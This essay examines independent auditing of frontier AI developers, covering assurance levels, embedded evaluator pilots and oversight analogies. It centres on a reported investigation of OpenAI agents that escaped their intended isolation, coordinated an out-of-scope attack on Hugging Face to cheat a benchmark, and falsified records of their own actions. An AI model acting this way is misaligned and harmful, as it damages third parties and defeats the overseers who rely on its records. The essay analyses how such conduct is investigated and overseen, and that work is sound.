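An audit that relies on the company's word supports much weaker conclusions than one that checks it, and readers need to know which kind they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best existing practice; recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
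| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until somebody achieves level 4, every audit will depend partly on the company's honesty. For example, a developer could hide a troublesome model from a level 1 auditor by leaving it off the list of systems to examine.

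Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its information security and how its leaders make safety decisions. They warn against drawing conclusions about a company from tests of one component. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper mainly proposes that they disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies' models. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations stand to gain from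 more auditing.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a hacking benchmark, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to cheat on the benchmark.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

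The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

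The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded everything else, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

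METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in a private version of the report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a note at the top of the published report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

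### How reliable the records were

OpenAI also chose the records for the first two visits, about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample left out agents that used the message board but didn't join the attack, so it couldn't show what share of the board's users did. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them another 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The report would have had a much weaker basis without those return visits. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts had a similar gap and missed an incident.

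In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search missed some cases they already knew about. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to notice.

The investigators had both the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, so they could partly check one record against the other. They took 100 random messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this check and their study of gaps in the transcripts, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The copy of the board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let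 them edit the board. The investigators saw no sign of successful edits and thought them unlikely.

The investigators also had far more text than they could read. At 250 words a minute, one person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take more than 30 years of full-time work even if each were only that long, and many were several times longer. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

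This model missed a large amount of data when drawing an early figure and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

### Whether the investigation was independent

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong commented that the methodology "would fail catastrophically" in a truly dangerous case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access was insufficient.

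The best evidence for the criticism comes from the investigators themselves. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The evaluators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled what they could study and see. Calling the investigation "independent" without describing its terms would mislead readers. The report describes those terms at length, so readers can judge each conclusion separately.

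The findings about what happened are well supported. Missing a tenth of the activity might change the count of 700 attackers somewhat, but it couldn't account for hundreds of agents openly discussing an attack they recognised as out of scope. Conclusions that something didn't happen are much weaker, because "we found no large-scale falsification" depends on records that some agents were trying to falsify. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable than the first kind of finding but more reliable than the second, since much of it relies on an AI analyst that tended to favour the agents.

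OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as a 37-page account of the whole incident, while METR and Redwood's 91-page report focuses on 7 to 13 July. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims. Readers have only OpenAI's explanation of why the safeguards failed, although the company says it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

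### Publishing evidence as well as a verdict

A month after the investigation, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring one biased in its favor.

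*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators with no financial tie to the companies for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. Being able to check the evidence helps readers who suspect an evaluator of exaggerating the danger, just as it helps those who suspect one of being too lenient.

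The Hugging Face report has a methodology appendix, explains how the investigators obtained their data, and marks several of its counts as uncertain. But it doesn't include the code the investigators used or the prompts they gave their AI analysts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The transcripts also remain with OpenAI.

A verdict is still useful to, for example, a hospital choosing a chatbot. Its managers won't read a 91-page report, but they reasonably want to know whether a competent outsider thinks the system is safe enough for the job. They can rely more on that opinion if other experts have had the chance to check it for mistakes.

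### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leaders of the frontier companies committed in September 2026 to hosting them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic pledged first, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

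GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for this kind of access. Much of the risk from a frontier model depends on how its developer uses and governs it internally, which a remote tester can't observe. An on-site evaluator can follow up unexpected results, and the company can keep tighter control of sensitive data. GovAI recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

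On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. Two months later, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

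| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's first pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control what they write and have no other significant business with the company | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI must approve its embedded staff |
| The company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements | Four organisations are taking part, each with its own subject |
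| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, can speak directly to the board, and accept redactions only for a few critical interests | A board committee gets Transluce's full report; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information more generally, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation, with funding that survives an unflattering report | OpenAI pays Transluce no fee that it could withdraw, but decides on every request for more access |
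| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

The restriction on internal-only models is the most damaging of these shortfalls. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an internal-only model, the board committee will learn of it, but Transluce won't tell the public.

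NPR reports other limits. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule may deter employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

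The pilots are still a clear improvement on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

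Evaluators and companies are likely to disagree about when to publish findings, whatever level of access the evaluators have. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But if the finding is that a company's alignment tests are unreliable, a long delay would mainly protect the company's reputation while people continued to rely on those tests.

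### Whether access leads to oversight

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises the question of how to ensure that evaluations produce useful results, which better access alone wouldn't settle. Suppose two evaluators each have six weeks of inside access to a company. One reads 50 transcripts chosen by the company, and the other reads 5,000 drawn at random from all of its agents' work. If neither finds any misconduct, the first has learned very little about how common it is. The second can put an upper limit of about 0.06% on the share of transcripts containing misconduct, provided the reviewers would have recognised it.

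*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published in the online journal Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Oversight normally requires someone who can act on a bad result. Under OpenAI's pilots, an evaluator can take a concern to executives and a board committee, but the company still decides what to do about it.

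*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence of what companies do. It collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings about frontier models in these reports, the study classified 211 as adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

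Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the study found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. The study documents some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

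The figures measure what companies acknowledge, so the 25 documented responses are a minimum. If developers had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, they would have dealt with about 57% of the total. OpenAI's statement that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its own analysis would not count by itself, because it mentions no specific change. The classifications also required judgement, and the lead author, Stephen Casper, signed the Forum's letter and is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. But an outsider can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public usually can't tell whether companies listened to evaluators, but only weak evidence that companies ignore them.

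### Financial auditors and air accident investigators

The Belfer Center also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remedies and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. In the United States, financial audit and air accident investigation handle the main questions differently.

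| | Audit of a listed company | Air accident investigation | METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A committee of the company's board | Nobody needs to; the law gives the job to a federal agency | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Who pays? | The company | Taxpayers | The evaluators' own funders; OpenAI covers computing |
| Who can compel records? | Regulators; an auditor who lacks records can refuse to approve the accounts | The agency, by subpoena | Neither evaluator; each can report limits on its access |
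| Who is liable? | The company for false accounts, and the auditor for serious failures of its own | Courts decide separately, and the agency assigns no blame | The law on evaluators is largely unsettled |

Companies pay their own financial auditors, which can compromise an audit but doesn't make every audit worthless. Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid the true condition of the energy company Enron, and in 2000 it earned more from other work for Enron than from auditing it. Congress later restricted the services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body would be useful in Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028.

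Investors may sue a financial auditor who carelessly misses a fraud, which gives the auditor a strong reason to check thoroughly. AI evaluators currently need legal protection more than they need that pressure, because a company with far more money could sue them over an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues want to protect good-faith work on condition that auditors follow established best practice, without which nobody would answer for a careless audit.

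Air accident investigators also depend on the companies involved. Boeing's engineers help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft, because few other people know the machines so well. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency in charge, decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. An investigation can therefore be independent even if companies take part, as long as they don't control its scope.

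The agency can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any it sends him or her. A similar rule for AI developers would produce the record that the Belfer Center could not find in 154 cases, even if companies remained free to disagree.

With similar powers, an investigator of the Hugging Face incident could have chosen the dates, asked why the safeguards failed and demanded transcripts without waiting for an invitation to return. The drawback is that full air accident investigations often take a year or more, while METR and Redwood published 44 days after the last day they examined. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so AI investigators would also need to copy the safety board's practice of publishing a preliminary report of the facts within weeks and explaining the causes later.
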